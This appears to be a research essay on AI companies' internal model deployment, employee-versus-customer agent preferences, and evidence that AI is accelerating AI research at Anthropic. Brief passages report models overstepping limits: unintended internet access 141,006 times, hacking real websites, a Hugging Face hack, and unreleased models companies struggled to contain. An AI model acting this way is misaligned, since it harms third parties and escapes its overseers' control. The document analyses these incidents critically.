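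Outside reviewers reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it. Between August 12 and October 29, METR received benchmark scores, internal training metrics and time with Anthropic's researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it also relied on the company's records and staff to judge how useful they were.

Anthropic has gradually given up some control over what METR publishes. It could have vetoed the review of the February report but did not, and it made no redactions. The same was true in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August edition from the text alone. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had made redactions and whether they affected any findings. METR also saw far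 more evidence in November, little of which was made public.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model's usefulness to employees does not always lead to its release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement for internal use but in August had no plan to release it, though the company was not slowing development in general.

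Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing Model 2. It may be specialized for internal tasks, since its lead over the Mythos models was large on CoBench but equal to only about a month of progress on a general capabilities index. It may be too dangerous to release. Or Anthropic may worry about speeding up other developers, which is also the reason it gave for redacting much of METR's evidence. If that worry was decisive, the model's usefulness to AI researchers was a reason not to sell it. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Code and released it.

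Letting staff use a model has also become a formal decision. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review was much shorter than one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

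By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a general policy of reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others doubted that the companies should train new ones at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies have struggled to contain or control in internal tests. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

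Mills's sources are anonymous, but both companies replied on the record. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

Past security incidents support Anthropic's point. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious ones, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the model still works where it can access the company's code and help build its successor.

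A company can also profit from a model without selling access to it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. According to Mills, some people favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders products for fields such as science and mathematics. Only employees would then use the models directly, and customers would have much less influence on how those models behave.

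### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

In September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. His follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation under which developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would restrict internal use, whereas a rule that covered only public release would let employees use the model for research from the first day.

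The wait could be a large part of a model's useful life inside a company. If a developer produced a new model every 120 days, its researchers could normally use each one for 120 days before the next arrived. The rule would leave them 30 to 60 days. They would lose a smaller share of the time if the cycle were longer.

Which models the rule covers would depend largely on what counts as "much stronger". Anthropic did not consider Model 2 as big a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so a developer could argue that the rule does not cover such a model. The rule might then never apply to a series of moderate improvements.

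A 90-day wait may also end before outside reviewers publish their findings. One starting on July 15 would have ended on October 13, more than three weeks before METR published its assessment of the July models. Evaluators would need to start earlier or work faster for their findings to affect what staff may do with a model. They would also have less evidence of the model's usefulness, because some of the best evidence comes from researchers using it. A small, closely monitored trial during the wait could provide some of that evidence.

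### What internal trials catch

Developers have good reason to let employees use models first. Employees run into defects before customers do and know whom to tell, and the company can withdraw a model from a few thousand employees more easily than from millions of users. Without internal use, a developer would have to rely on tests that are increasingly inadequate for its models. Mowshowitz, who is skeptical of much of Anthropic's safety case, also considers monitored pilot use valuable.

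The size of a trial determines which defects it can find. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 50,000 sessions. A trial of 5,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including even one case. A trial of 200,000 sessions would include four cases on average and has a 98% chance of including at least one. A company running tens of thousands of agents at once can complete that many sessions quickly, so broad internal use is a powerful way to find rare failures. A limited first trial like Model 2's is safer but will miss most of these failures.

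Someone must also notice the failure. If employees or monitoring software recognize only one case in ten, the chance of finding the defect in 200,000 sessions drops from 98% to 33%. Anthropic has missed a large problem in its own tests. During one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company discovered this only through a retrospective review it undertook after events at OpenAI.

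Trials also depend on what employees choose to report. They will probably complain sooner about an agent that interrupts them than about one whose wrong guesses cause trouble for another team or for people outside the company.

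## Whether employees select for different behavior than customers do

Employees' habits affect which Claude Code features the public gets. In the conversation that Willison transcribed, Cat Wu said that new features go first to all of Anthropic's staff and to some early customers. The company releases a feature only if enough people use it and keep using it. Customers may therefore never see a feature that staff abandoned, though they can reject one that staff liked. Premise 5 is that such choices lead to different models and products than customers alone would select.

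Suppose employees want an agent that works all day without asking a question. Customers might never want one, however long they had used agents (divergence). They might want one later and less strongly, so that employees' demand brings it to market before most customers are ready (a head start). Or they might be about to ask for one anyway, so that the same agent would have been built at about the same time without employees' demand (a forecast). Premise 5 is true in the first two cases and false in the third.

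### Seven differences between staff and customers

Price should lead employees to give agents more autonomy than customers do. OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff use, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex users inside and outside the company. If an unattended agent spends four hours on the wrong approach, an employee loses some time, while a customer also loses money or part of a usage allowance. Customers therefore have an extra reason to check an agent's plan before it starts.

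Expertise can lead people to give an agent more autonomy or less. AI staff can describe a task precisely and recognize a bad answer, so they can leave an agent alone for longer, but they can also tell when to interrupt it. Someone who can't read code may delegate fully because they have no alternative. Such users are increasingly common. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on personal plans rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. They may want fewer questions about code than any engineer does.

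Access to unreleased models mainly affects timing. An employee who gets a stronger model two months early can hand over larger tasks that much sooner, and customers can catch up once the company releases the model. Employees are also closer to the people who train the models, so their complaints reach training more directly. This gives their preferences more influence, whether they want models to be more autonomous or less.

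Employees' tolerance of errors probably leads them to favor autonomy, at least for experimental code that they will throw away. They know the tool's typical mistakes and can often ask the person who built it for a fix. A bank changing its payment system can tolerate far fewer errors. But a hobbyist may tolerate more than either, and a mistake in a training run can be very expensive, so this difference depends on the task as much as on the employer.

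When an engineer at a company lets an agent run unchecked, colleagues bear part of the harm from its mistakes. This is as true at a bank as at Anthropic, but a freelancer whose agent deletes the only copy of a project has no colleagues to share the loss. Employees of any company are therefore likely to be more willing to accept autonomy than people who work alone. An AI company has an extra reason for caution, because an accident with its own agent is bad publicity for its product.

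Customers can also cancel, which limits any autonomy they find harmful or useless. Employees may have less freedom to refuse, especially at a company like Google, which ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool. If staff can't easily stop using a tool, their continued use is weak evidence that they like it. Claude Code's early users at Anthropic seem to have had a real choice, since they adopted it on one another's recommendation.

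Most of these differences should lead staff to want more autonomy than customers do, or to want it sooner, but none of them shows that customers would dislike the result.

### Lead users

Other industries have had users whose needs ran ahead of the market. Eric von Hippel (1986), in *Lead Users*, started from a problem in market research. When a product is very new, most potential users lack the experience to judge what they would need from it. The proposed solution was to study the few people who already have the need. A later chapter, von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, defines these lead users by two conditions:

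1. They face needs that will become general in a market, but months or years before most of that market does.
2. They stand to benefit significantly from a solution.

AI companies' employees easily meet the second condition, because better agents speed up their own work. Like other lead users, they also build what they can't buy, as Claude Code's history shows. The first condition is harder to judge because it depends on what customers will need later. Many customers may soon need to keep track of ten agents at once, but very few will ever need an agent that watches a training run on thousands of chips. The same researcher can be a lead user of one feature and just an unusual user of another.

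Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested the lead user method on software for designing circuit boards. They chose the trend toward packing components more densely. They screened 136 users and identified 38 who were ahead of this trend and expected to gain from better software. Of these, 87% reported having built their own system, compared with 1% of the others.

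Experts from five such firms then specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. A larger sample of users compared this design with three alternatives: their own current system, the best commercial product, and a program one lead user had built for laying out curved boards. Most other firms had no practical use for that program, so including it tested whether people would favor anything that sounded advanced.

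The experts' design was the first choice of 78.6% of respondents, and the curved-board program of 6.5%. Lead users and ordinary users largely agreed, with 92.3% and 80.5% choosing the experts' design. Respondents were also more likely to say they would buy it than the best commercial product, even if it cost twice as much. Only 71 people gave usable answers, and they were judging one-page descriptions. Still, this is what we would expect if lead users' preferences forecast those of ordinary users, who wanted the same design once it was described to them.

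A manufacturer that had watched only the firm with the curved-board program would have built something few others wanted. Von Hippel warned that lead users' needs typically differ somewhat from those of the later market, so the test included a check with ordinary users. An AI company can more easily skip this check, because its lead users are its own employees and some of them train the models.

### OpenAI's comparison of three groups

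The Codex study compares staff and customers directly. Johnston and colleagues divided users into individuals on personal plans (including the free one), members of organizations on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI employees. Most of their figures run to June 11, 2026. Automated classifiers labeled the users' messages, and the researchers worked with anonymized totals without reading the messages themselves.

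One classifier sorted requests by the kind of person making them, such as a developer, and another by type of task. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, inferred seniority and occupation from job titles at outside firms. It also estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete a request without AI.

The samples differ from one measure to the next. The team used 3% of users to measure growth by type of user and 4% of individual and organizational users to compare tasks. The estimates of task length come from only 0.1% of individual accounts, all held by users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. There is no corresponding estimate for organizations or for OpenAI's staff.

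The main comparison uses output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. For each group, the study reports how many of the combined Codex and ChatGPT tokens came from Codex.

| | OpenAI workers | Organizational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex within 28 days | almost all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
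| Codex users who never ran agents in parallel in one week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow (a "skill") in one week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Token shares exaggerate how many people have switched, because agents generate so much text. In organizations, Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens although only 17.3% of users used it. The average Codex user there generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user generated in ChatGPT. Codex's 99.8% share of tokens at OpenAI has the same bias, and it falls to a little over 85% when each worker is weighted equally.

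None of these measures counts how often people intervened, and an agent that asks for approval after every step still produces tokens. The figures for parallel work are more relevant to autonomy, because someone with five agents running can't watch each of them closely. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in the week. Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel never had more than two running at once. However, two agents counted as parallel if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds, which is a low threshold.

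Within OpenAI, the median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on June 11, while an employee at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 agent-hours a day. Those heavy users may have an outsized influence on what the company thinks an agent should do.

### Other explanations for the gap

The difference also appears between people in the same job, which mostly rules out the explanation that it comes from OpenAI employing many engineers and researchers. The average engineer at OpenAI generated 99% of their tokens in Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer at an outside organization. For lawyers, the figures were more than 85% and 1.9%.

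But many of those outside engineers didn't use Codex at all, and the study covers only OpenAI's products. An engineer whose employer pays for ChatGPT to write documents and Claude Code to write software would count as not using agents. Pooling the tokens of all outside engineers, which gives heavy users more weight, raises Codex's share to 88.3%. The engineers who had adopted Codex therefore look much more like OpenAI's staff than the average suggests.

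Company encouragement probably explains part of the gap. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to roughly 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and urging teams to use Codex across their work. The tool was also improving, but lawyers' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much in four weeks.

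Free use could explain much of the parallel work. Someone with a usage limit has a reason to run one agent at a time and see whether it succeeds, whereas an OpenAI employee can start five and discard four. The study can't separate this effect from a preference for autonomy. But free use is still relevant to premise 5, not just a distortion. If employees develop wasteful habits because agents are free, and those habits influence training, customers get a model suited to people who don't pay for it.

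The data also come from OpenAI, which has a product to sell, and all the authors work there, some as paid contractors. The Next Web (2026) mentions skepticism about the self-reported figures in OpenAI's research on its internal adoption. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is not representative, but they present it as a view of what agent use may look like when there are few barriers to adoption. This is the forecast reading, and it suits a company that wants customers to follow its example.

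Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's customers adopt agents in the same way as its staff, only later. Agent use in outside organizations in June 2026 looked much like use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025, with engineers relying on agents and other departments lagging. This puts outside organizations roughly six to eleven months behind. If they keep following at the same pace, agents should dominate in almost all of their departments by the first half of 2027. A long plateau would suggest that OpenAI's staff differ from customers in more than timing.

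### Customers who hand over larger tasks

Individual users still moved toward larger tasks, although they had no training sessions from an employer's Codex team and no colleagues who had built it. The share of sampled individual users who sent Codex at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests that would have taken at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

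This is good evidence against divergence on the size of tasks, and it fits either a head start or a forecast. But the figures overstate how much each request changed, because people who send more requests have more chances to cross the line. If every request has a probability *q* of being that large, the share of users who send at least one among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.5% chance of being large (*q* = 0.5%), the chance of making at least one large request is 2.0% for a person who makes four requests and 25.6% for a person who makes 59. Heavier use could in principle explain the whole rise, but a fifteenfold increase in requests per person seems unlikely. It is more plausible that people made more requests and that each was more likely to be large. Four times as many requests, each three and a half times as likely to be large, would produce about the same result.

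The classifier adds some uncertainty. The team checked it on 1,000 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, where its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so this is weak evidence that the classifier can distinguish a six-hour job from a ten-hour one. A consistent error would not produce a twelvefold rise, but longer and more detailed prompts might make the same work look bigger.

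Sending an agent a large request also doesn't mean leaving it to work alone. The first message in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People seem to start with a big request and follow it with narrower corrections.

The rise in long tasks from customers also doesn't show whether employees' use predicted what customers would have wanted anyway or helped shape it. These customers were choosing among models that OpenAI's staff had already used and influenced. If employees' needs had led the company to train for long tasks, customers would send more of them because the model had become good at them.

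Some evidence indicates that customers asked for autonomy themselves, which would support the view that employees' preferences predict what customers will want. Willison wrote in his notes from an Anthropic event that the retailer Mercado Libre, with 23,000 engineers, was aiming for "90% autonomous coding by Q3 this year". The speakers also said customers had asked to spend less time on code review. Both claims come from a company promoting its product, but a customer's numerical target is stronger evidence than polite praise. Demand for Codex also grew quickly, from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to roughly 8 million by mid-July, according to counts that OpenAI executives posted.

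ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose agent that operated a web browser, did much worse. Customers were free to stop using it, and The Information reports, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, that its paying weekly users fell from a peak of four million around launch to below one million within a few months. OpenAI also halved its forecast for revenue from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

ChatGPT Agent's reported loss of users doesn't prove that customers disliked autonomy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* says people didn't know what to do with it or didn't know it existed, and mentions problems with speed, reliability and security. If OpenAI's staff had used the product heavily while customers left, that would be evidence that the two groups select for different behavior, but neither article covers internal use.

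### When staff and customers disagreed

There is more evidence that employees and customers differ in how much of the agent's work they want to see. In early 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it was reading and showed only a summary such as "Read 3 files". Boris Cherny explained in an online discussion that Anthropic had tried the change internally for over a month and that most users preferred it, but that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

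One of the objectors was the chief technology officer of a company with a large business codebase. Files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, so the agent often starts in the wrong place. Seeing the file names for the first three seconds let this customer leave the agent alone and switch to another session. For a user who relies on a screen reader, the short display gave no useful information, and the detailed one made the screen reader read out far too much.

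Cherny changed an existing setting to bring the names back and wrote, "We can no longer design for ourselves". This is the closest published case to a feature that staff accepted and paying customers rejected. The two groups may have differed because Anthropic's engineers work in code that they and their agents have been through many times, so they have less need to check where the agent is looking.

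The case is limited evidence because people who comment on such a change are mostly those it annoyed, and Anthropic published no figures on how many users or staff disliked it. Cherny also expected that the company might be able to hide more as models improve and people trust them more, in which case the disagreement was about when to do so.

Customers raised a similar concern that May. In *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, Olson (2026) reported on developers at Claude Code workshops in London. The developers worried about who would be accountable if such autonomous agents caused harm, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*. Some complained that Claude Code no longer showed the model's reasoning. Wu told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and blamed poor communication. These were only a few conversations, but people who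 attend a workshop on a coding agent are not opposed to using one.

Even when staff want the same things as customers, they can also misjudge how well the agent works for customers because they use a different version of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the agent worse for customers in March and April 2026. At first, neither the company's internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems customers reported. One reason was that an experiment running only on Anthropic's internal version made a bug harder to find. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

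Another of the three changes lowered the agent's default effort level, which affects how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Anthropic made the change because some customers had found the agent so slow that it seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Customers then complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after about a month. Customers preferred to wait longer for better work, at least by default, although the internal tests had supported the faster setting.

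Most users had kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternative easier to find. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of what people want when the company has chosen the default. The same is true of auto mode, which many customers now use because it is on by default.

Anthropic's employees seemed to have a clear head start with auto mode before it became the default. They had it from January 2026, and the public got it on March 24. By July, Wu said, almost everyone at Anthropic used it, while many new customers still liked approving individual edits. When Claude Code was new, Wu had also read every permission prompt "extremely carefully", so those customers may just have been at a stage that Anthropic's employees had already passed through.

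Employees don't always push for fewer questions. Thariq Shihipar built the tool that Claude Code uses to ask users questions. Its behavior was hard to test automatically, so the team relied mainly on its own experience of using it. That internal use helped give the agent a better way to ask for guidance.

The evidence favors the view that employees pushed models toward larger tasks and fewer permission prompts before customers did, although employees may only have anticipated customer demand, since some customers wanted the same things. The two groups most plausibly select for different behavior where employees know the code well enough to do without information that customers need.

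### A comparison that could separate the readings

A company could test this with a feature that removes a chance to intervene, such as letting the agent start work without showing its plan. It would offer the feature to employees and to paying customers with similar jobs, experience and codebases. Everyone would use the same model and public version of the software. Because people tend to keep defaults, half of each group would start with the feature on and half with it off, and everyone could change the setting. The company would count how many people in each group were using the feature after one month and after six.

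| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Staff keep the feature; customers reject it both times | Divergence |
| Staff keep it; customers reject it at first but choose it after six months | A head start |
| Both groups keep it from the beginning | A forecast |

Some of the customers should get unlimited free use during the trial, as OpenAI's employees do. Suppose 80% of employees end up with the feature on, compared with 40% of paying customers and 65% of customers with free use. Price would account for 25 points of the 40-point gap between employees and paying customers. The other 15 would have to come from other differences, such as expertise or encouragement from managers.

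The trial also needs an equivalent of the curved-board program, a feature useful only to AI researchers, such as an automatic restart for failed training runs. If ordinary customers were just as keen on that feature, their enthusiasm for the other one would be weak evidence that they had a use for it.

The last row of the table needs one more check, because customers might like a feature immediately even if they would not have asked for it for another year. Employees would then have sped up its arrival. Dated customer requests could settle this. If customers were asking for longer unattended runs before employees had them, their demand didn't depend on staff. If the requests began only after release, it is more likely that employees sped up the feature's arrival.

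Anthropic may already have enough data for a simpler comparison, because it gives unreleased features to both its staff and some early customers. A list of the features that one group kept using and the other dropped would be better evidence about premise 5 than any published figure on how much either group uses agents. It would also include the features that employees abandoned, which most customers never got to try.

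## Whether the loop speeds itself up

Premise 6 is that better models help a company build their successors faster. AI might raise the pace of research to a new, steady level, or each new model might speed up research more than the last one did, so that the pace keeps rising. There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The evidence that the pace keeps rising is weaker, and much of the data that could settle the question is not public.

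### When a loop runs away

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capability, and now gain 20 because agents help the researchers. If the agents keep helping by the same amount, the models will keep gaining 20 points a year. If each year's agents help more than the last year's, the models might gain 30 points next year and 45 the year after.

How far such a loop goes depends on how much each round returns. Say that one unit of AI-driven progress makes AI better at research, and that this yields *g* more units in the next round. Those *g* units yield *g*² in the round after that, and so on. For *g* below 1, the total is

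1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

| *g* | Total progress from one initial unit |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At *g* = 1 each round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each adds more. A real company would eventually run short of chips, data or ideas, which would bring *g* down. A rough estimate of *g* can also mislead. In the table, mistaking 0.3 for 0.5 changes the total by about half a unit, but mistaking 0.7 for 0.9 triples it.

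### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

By the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

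1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes up 60% of a 40-hour week and AI makes it eight times faster. The 24 hours of coding shrink to 3 and the other 16 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 19 hours, which is about 2.1 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 16 hours, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Someone who kept the same mix and worked 2.1 times as fast would merge 2.1 times as much code. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much, so they must now be writing far more code for every experiment they interpret or decision they make. Some of this code would presumably not have been worth writing by hand.

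Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models that allow for this change in the mix to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person produces with AI than without it. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, as it may have done in an earlier METR trial. Help with other kinds of work would raise the estimate. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the modeling.

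Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so making them 2.5 times as productive does not make the models improve 2.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough conversion. If people work *L* times faster with the same computing power for experiments, algorithms improve about *L*^0.55 times faster. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. The overall speed-up is therefore

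⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

With Kwa's uplift of 2.5, this comes to about 1.4. The exponent is a guess, and values from 0.3 to 0.7 would give results from 1.2 to 1.6. On these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code less than doubled progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

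METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team was not unanimous, according to Brinsa, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

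The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first reason would weaken the case for a doubling. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also weaken it, because the comparison would then start from an unusually low rate.

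Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. METR could date them by the day most of Anthropic's employees got access.

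Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of what might slow research down. Brinsa quotes METR as saying readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

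METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. AP (2026) made it sound broader by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so they are becoming less useful for measuring how much better a new model is.

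### Separating AI from other causes

An index can rise faster without AI doing any research if a company buys more chips, hires more people or discovers a better training method.

METR was most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for faster progress, because it had Anthropic's compute figures. This removes an obvious alternative explanation, since larger training runs have long been a main source of progress.

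Hiring was harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

New methods are a plausible alternative explanation for acceleration because they have caused it before. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can make capabilities improve faster for years, even if people did all the research.

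METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons behind it.

The guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration affects the result less than the size of the acceleration does. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same 80% gives about 1.3. If AI's share were 50% and the total 1.9, the result would be 1.45.

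Nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use agents. A weaker test would compare how much each stage of model training has sped up. If AI is the main cause of the speedup, the stages where researchers rely on agents most should have sped up most, whereas a speedup from hiring would probably appear in the stages where the new people went to work. METR did not publish figures for individual stages, so outsiders cannot apply this test.

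### What employees say and what trials find

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its staff on Slack about Mythos Preview. The median estimate was that it multiplied their output by four. The company published this figure in the model's system card and said it took the result seriously.

Redwood Research replied that a true fourfold uplift would be alarming, and that the real figure was probably about 1.55. Much of the disagreement is about what the number measures. Redwood Research's strictest definition is how much faster everyone would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. A looser one is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken by hand. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, and would have skipped the chart without the agent. The looser definition counts nine hours saved,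 although losing the chart might have slowed the project very little.

A larger METR survey shows how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. Their median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been in the past.

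Redwood Research also disputed Anthropic's view of how far the company was from doubling its progress. Published estimates of the uplift needed to double progress differ greatly.

| Source | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | about 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about ten times the uplift it then observed, so roughly 40 |

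Cotra derives the estimate in two steps. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Better algorithms depend on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed must rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.

Even Anthropic's October emoji polls of its staff averaged only about 12. If progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's April estimate of how far there was still to go was much too high.

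Controlled trials don't rely on self-assessment, but they have had trouble keeping up with new models. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, but the gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is still a reason to distrust polls.

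METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who switched to other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

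A newer study design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is closer to what premise 6 requires than any comparison with unaided work, because it measures how much more one model helps than an earlier one. But the pilot covers only one task, and its outcome is easy to measure, which is the kind of task where AI helps most.

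Codex's engineers are building the kind of agent they use, so their output is another source of evidence about the loop. Epoch AI examined changes that 41 core contributors made to the public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By those estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

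The earlier 2% is only about two days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a more reliable comparison because it covers 422 days, and the share then was 0.7%. The increase is therefore real if the AI judges were consistent, though on three quarters of days in the latest period the output was still worth less than 12 hours. Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

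### Whether each round adds more than the last

Even to keep progress steady at twice the old pace, AI has to keep becoming more useful to researchers, unless computing power grows faster too. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Companies used to make up for this by hiring, but their workforces still grow at about the old rate. A lasting doubling would therefore be evidence that newer models help more than older ones, but not that the pace will keep increasing.

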